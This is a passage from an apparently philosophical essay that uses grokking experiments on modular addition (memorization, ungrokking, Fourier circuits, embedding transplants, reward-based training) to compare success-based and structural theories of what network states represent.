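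Memorized answers can depend on the mechanism that produces correct ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. The model at first answered these problems correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers, and only later learned the false ones. This is the reverse of the order in grokking.

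Once the model had memorized the false answers, Du and colleagues read off the answer it would have given if it had stopped just before its last layer. The first digit matched the correct sum about half the time and the false answer about a tenth of the time. After the last layer, it almost always matched the false answer. In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as whom Adam's mentor has a crush on. Removing the intermediate result, the mentor's identity, also made the model worse at giving the false answers it had memorized. These models learned to generalize before they memorized, so the results may not apply to a network that memorizes first. But the results show that a wrong answer can come from a process that includes a correct intermediate state.

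### Taking training pairs away

Varma and colleagues reversed grokking by shrinking the training set. They trained networks on the entire addition table modulo 113, then continued training on only 390 to 1,494 of its pairs. The networks still got all of those pairs right, but when the remaining set was small enough, their accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to almost zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. With around 800 to 1,000 pairs remaining, some networks ended up with about 70% accuracy on the removed pairs. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted from the relative efficiency of the two mechanisms.

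Ungrokking is a useful comparison for theories that base content on history. Suppose one network ungroks on 400 pairs and another memorizes the same 400 from scratch. Both get those pairs right and most others wrong. However, the checker once accepted 90 as the first network's answer to 60 + 30, and it has never assessed the second network on that pair.

A success theorist who counts past successes can therefore say that the first network's later answer of 12 to 60 + 30 is a false claim about a sum. The rival interpretation, that the network's states are only about a list of 400 pairs, fits the recent feedback but not the earlier feedback. For the second network, both interpretations fit all the feedback it has received. If the two networks now work in the same way, a theorist who considers only present structure has to treat them alike.

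A network can get a pair wrong while the circuit still contributes to its scores. Varma and colleagues estimated the circuit's strength relative to memorization and found that it changed smoothly with the size of the training set, by a factor of about a million. Their measure is rough, and they warn that it tends to count some of memorization's contribution as the circuit's. Still, it suggests that the circuit's contribution fades gradually as the training set shrinks. If the circuit's states have content only while their structure helps with the answers, that content would also fade gradually.

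Generalization can also stop partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, sizes at which the two mechanisms are about equally efficient. At least six of the networks settled well below 100% accuracy, including one at 83%. Others stopped improving for a time. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% accuracy on the held-out pairs after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

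A theory based on success with all pairs needs a threshold for how much success is enough, and 55% has no obvious significance. A structural theory doesn't need such a threshold, because the circuit can keep its content even where memorization outweighs it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the second rise came from a new and more efficient circuit, perhaps with different frequencies. If so, the numbers would have moved to new places on new circles, but the circuit would still have added their angles, so the content would have stayed the same even though its vehicle changed.

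Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the vehicle more directly in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how the learning signal was divided among the neurons. The usual training method produced a Fourier circuit that used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, the circuit spread over about 254. Switching training methods after grokking also redistributed an existing circuit, without loss of accuracy. Since the network still added in the same way and gave the same answers, neither theory gives any reason to think that its states changed meaning.

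### Training without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues trained their network without weight decay, it apparently never formed the circuit, so it remained as the ordinary network was at epoch 1,400, correct on the training pairs but on little else. A success theorist who thinks the memorizing network already represents sums must also think that a network that never learns to add represents them, while a structural theorist can say that it never does.

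Rounding errors may partly explain why memorization persists. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that without weight decay, grokking sometimes begins and then abruptly stops. Training continues to raise the score of each correct answer, and eventually the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the score leads each of the 112 other answers by about 22 points. The loss on that training pair is then exactly zero, so the pair no longer changes the weights.

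In that case the checker still compares answers, but the comparison has no effect for many pairs. A partly formed circuit could remain in the network and contribute to its scores, even though no further feedback strengthens the circuit. Theories based on learning history can still count the feedback that built the circuit, so it can keep any content it had gained.

A circuit can form without weight decay. Doshi and colleagues trained networks without it that learned to add but also kept their memorized entries. They used a different loss, which measures the distance from fixed target scores, so training did not push the scores up indefinitely. Without weight decay, then, memorized answers tend to survive, and whether a circuit also forms depends on other features of the training. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may itself slightly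 favour efficient solutions.

The learning procedure can have a similar effect. In every run that Sager and colleagues report, the network fitted its training pairs, but with some procedures it never generalized. So a network can succeed on its training pairs without ever developing the right structure, even when it has the same task and basic design as networks that do generalize.

### Transplanted embeddings

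Another approach is to supply some of the structure at the start. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took the embeddings from networks that had grokked one operation modulo 97, put them into new networks, and kept them fixed while training the other weights on a different operation.

Embeddings from addition made subtraction faster to learn, and embeddings from subtraction did the same for addition. Embeddings from multiplication hindered both, even when networks trained on 90% of the table. Networks given addition embeddings needed 30% of the table to learn the harder formula 2a + b, while networks that started from scratch needed half.

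The poor results with multiplication would make sense if the embeddings put the numbers in the wrong order for addition. The nonzero numbers modulo 97 can be arranged in a ring that runs 1, 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on, with each number five times the one before. Multiplying by a nonzero number moves every number the same distance round this ring, but adding a number does not. Furuta and colleagues found that multiplication embeddings used all the ordinary frequencies about equally, which is what such a reordering would produce. Well-organized embeddings can therefore be a poor basis for addition if their organization suits another operation.

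However, networks with fixed random embeddings still grokked. Each embedding has 128 numbers and there are only 97 symbols, so a later layer can almost certainly recover any arrangement of the symbols from them, including circles. Circles in the embeddings are therefore helpful but not necessary. To find the states that represent numbers in such a network, one would have to look in later layers.

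Just after circles are transplanted into a new network, its later weights are still random and don't use the angles to add. The network also doesn't yet succeed reliably, so Shea's theory and a success theory agree that its states don't yet represent sums. The two theories could disagree only once training begins.

### Structure from the start

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, used the same task as Nanda and colleagues but changed the network's design to make it less able to memorize. The vector of activations passing through the network always has the same length, so only its direction can carry information. Yildirim calls this a bounded sphere. Some versions also started with the numbers already on circles at five frequencies.

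The table gives the average epoch at which ten networks of each kind generalized. The learning rate determines how much the weights change at each step.

| Network | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Sphere, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Sphere, without weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Sphere and ready-made circles, without weight decay | 2,100 | 711 |

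In the networks with a sphere, accuracy on training pairs and held-out pairs rose together, with no separate period of memorization. The finished networks used the familiar Fourier circuit, and their accuracy stayed above 99% when Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in their scores. Making attention treat all three input symbols equally in otherwise standard networks also removed the delay before held-out accuracy rose.

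The ready-made circles made surprisingly little difference. At the lower learning rate, the sphere shortened training by more than 51,000 epochs, and the circles shortened it by only another 380. Having numbers on circles is apparently a small part of what the network needs, since it still has to learn to add the angles and turn the result into an answer. This supports Shea's distinction between a correspondence that is merely present and one that the system exploits.

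The sphere doesn't speed up learning on every task. On the shuffles of five objects, eight out of ten standard networks learned to generalize, but none of the networks with a sphere did within 100,000 epochs. The sphere networks all got their training problems right but stayed near chance on the others. Yildirim concludes that the design has to suit the symmetry of the task.

Other studies have shortened the delay in other ways. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes networks that improve steadily instead of suddenly after receiving embeddings from a smaller, weaker network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks with learnable activation functions developed wave-like ones. These networks learned addition modulo 27 about ten times faster than ReLU networks and showed almost no delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) confirms that smaller starting weights can also remove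 the delay.

If success on both kinds of pairs rises together with structure, success-based and structural theories imply that content begins at nearly the same time. This leaves open which theory is right about the long plateau when it does occur. It would help to measure the circuit during these faster runs too, since Yildirim's spectral tests were run only on networks that had already learned.

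A network can even add without having learned to. Doshi and colleagues give a formula, based on Gromov's work, that sets every weight in a network using cosine waves. With enough neurons, the network adds correctly even though nothing has ever checked its answers. Unlike an accidental copy of a trained network, it was designed by people to add, and on Shea's theory their intention can take the place of a history of training.

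### Rewards instead of answers

A pass-or-fail reward would fit success semantics better than the usual loss, because it depends on the answer the network gives. Researchers have recently found sudden improvements under such rewards, but in language models and on different tasks.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models had to write programs for problems they had never solved, and received a reward only if a program passed every test. At first they learned nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for a while before returning to the strict reward, and the models suddenly discovered a strategy that worked. This was a jump in success on the training task itself, whereas in modular addition that success is complete before the change of interest occurs. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical account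 of similar plateaus and jumps when only the final result earns a reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on a single problem kept improving on test problems, whose answers were not checked during training, after its accuracy on the training problem had levelled off. The researchers distinguish this from grokking because the improvement was due mainly to the part of training that makes rewarded answers more likely, not to weight decay. The model had also learned a great deal from text beforehand, so the improvement may have come from abilities it already had.

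None of these studies trains a network on modular addition, so it remains unclear whether the Fourier circuit would replace memorization under a pass-or-fail reward. Once the network answered every training pair correctly, all its answers would earn the same reward, and the feedback would, on average, stop changing the weights. Weight decay would then shrink the weights until mistakes reappeared, and the reward would strengthen whatever prevented those mistakes. This might favour the more efficient mechanism, as ordinary training does, but it would take an experiment to find out.

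### A whole table without structure

Suppose a network has memorized all 12,769 sums and only looks them up. This is a thought experiment, since training on the whole table does not seem to produce such a network. When Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, the networks developed the Fourier circuit.

A network that stores each answer separately would be easy to build by hand. It could have one ReLU neuron for each pair of symbols. The neuron for 100 and 50 would receive 1 if the first symbol is 100, 1 if the second is 50, and a constant −1. It would then output 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, and its output would be added to the score for the answer 37. Connecting this neuron to the score for 38 instead would not affect any other answer.

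This network succeeds completely. The 113 pairs on its list for 37 are exactly the pairs that add up to 37, so no rival operation fits its answers. If the network has a checker or some other standard of success, a success theorist can say that the state for 37 means that the sum is 37. Under a theory that requires an exploited structure, the state does not have that meaning, because each neuron handles a single pair and nothing in the network uses the relations between numbers.

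Shea's theory is more flexible because it also allows content based on correlation. The state for 37 occurs exactly when the sum is 37, and this correlation could explain the network's success if the network had a task. The state could then represent the sum without representing 37 as a place on a ring. Shea's theory would differ from the success theory about how the network represents numbers, but not about whether it represents sums.

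Researchers could also run a cleaner version of the grokking experiment by starting with the hand-built network and continuing to train it on the whole table with weight decay. If the circuit is more efficient than the separate entries, it should gradually replace them, provided that training can get from one to the other. The network could get all 12,769 answers right throughout, and there would be no held-out pairs on which its success could change. A success theorist would therefore have no reason to say that the content had changed, whereas a structural theorist would expect the states to gain content as the circuit took over.

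### A random table

At the opposite extreme, the accepted answers are random and have nothing to do with arithmetic. In experiments, big enough networks have memorized such answers. Varma and colleagues used them to test their claim that memorizing more pairs requires larger weights, and confirmed it.

If the table assigns each pair one random answer, the state for 37 leads to success on about 113 pairs that share only that answer. A success theorist can say that the state means the pair is on this list, but not that the pair has a particular sum. A structural theorist will find no correspondence with addition that the network uses. Both theories therefore imply that the network does not represent sums, although its checker may mark as many answers correct as it would for a network that adds.

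Comparing such a network with one that has memorized real sums could show whether the second has anything arithmetical about it before grokking. If the two worked the same way, a success theorist would have to explain their difference in content by something outside the networks, such as how people made the list. Liu and Lu provide some evidence that real sums make a difference early on. When their training data contained both true and false entries, the networks learned the false ones slightly faster.

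The layout of the table may explain this. No sum repeats within a row or column, so the other true entries in the row for 60 don't favour 90 as the answer to 60 + 30. A false entry, however, can repeat an answer that the network has already learned to associate with one of the numbers. If this is right, a regularity in the addition table already affects the early network. But many tables that correspond to no kind of addition share this regularity, so sensitivity to it would not be enough to make the network's states about sums.
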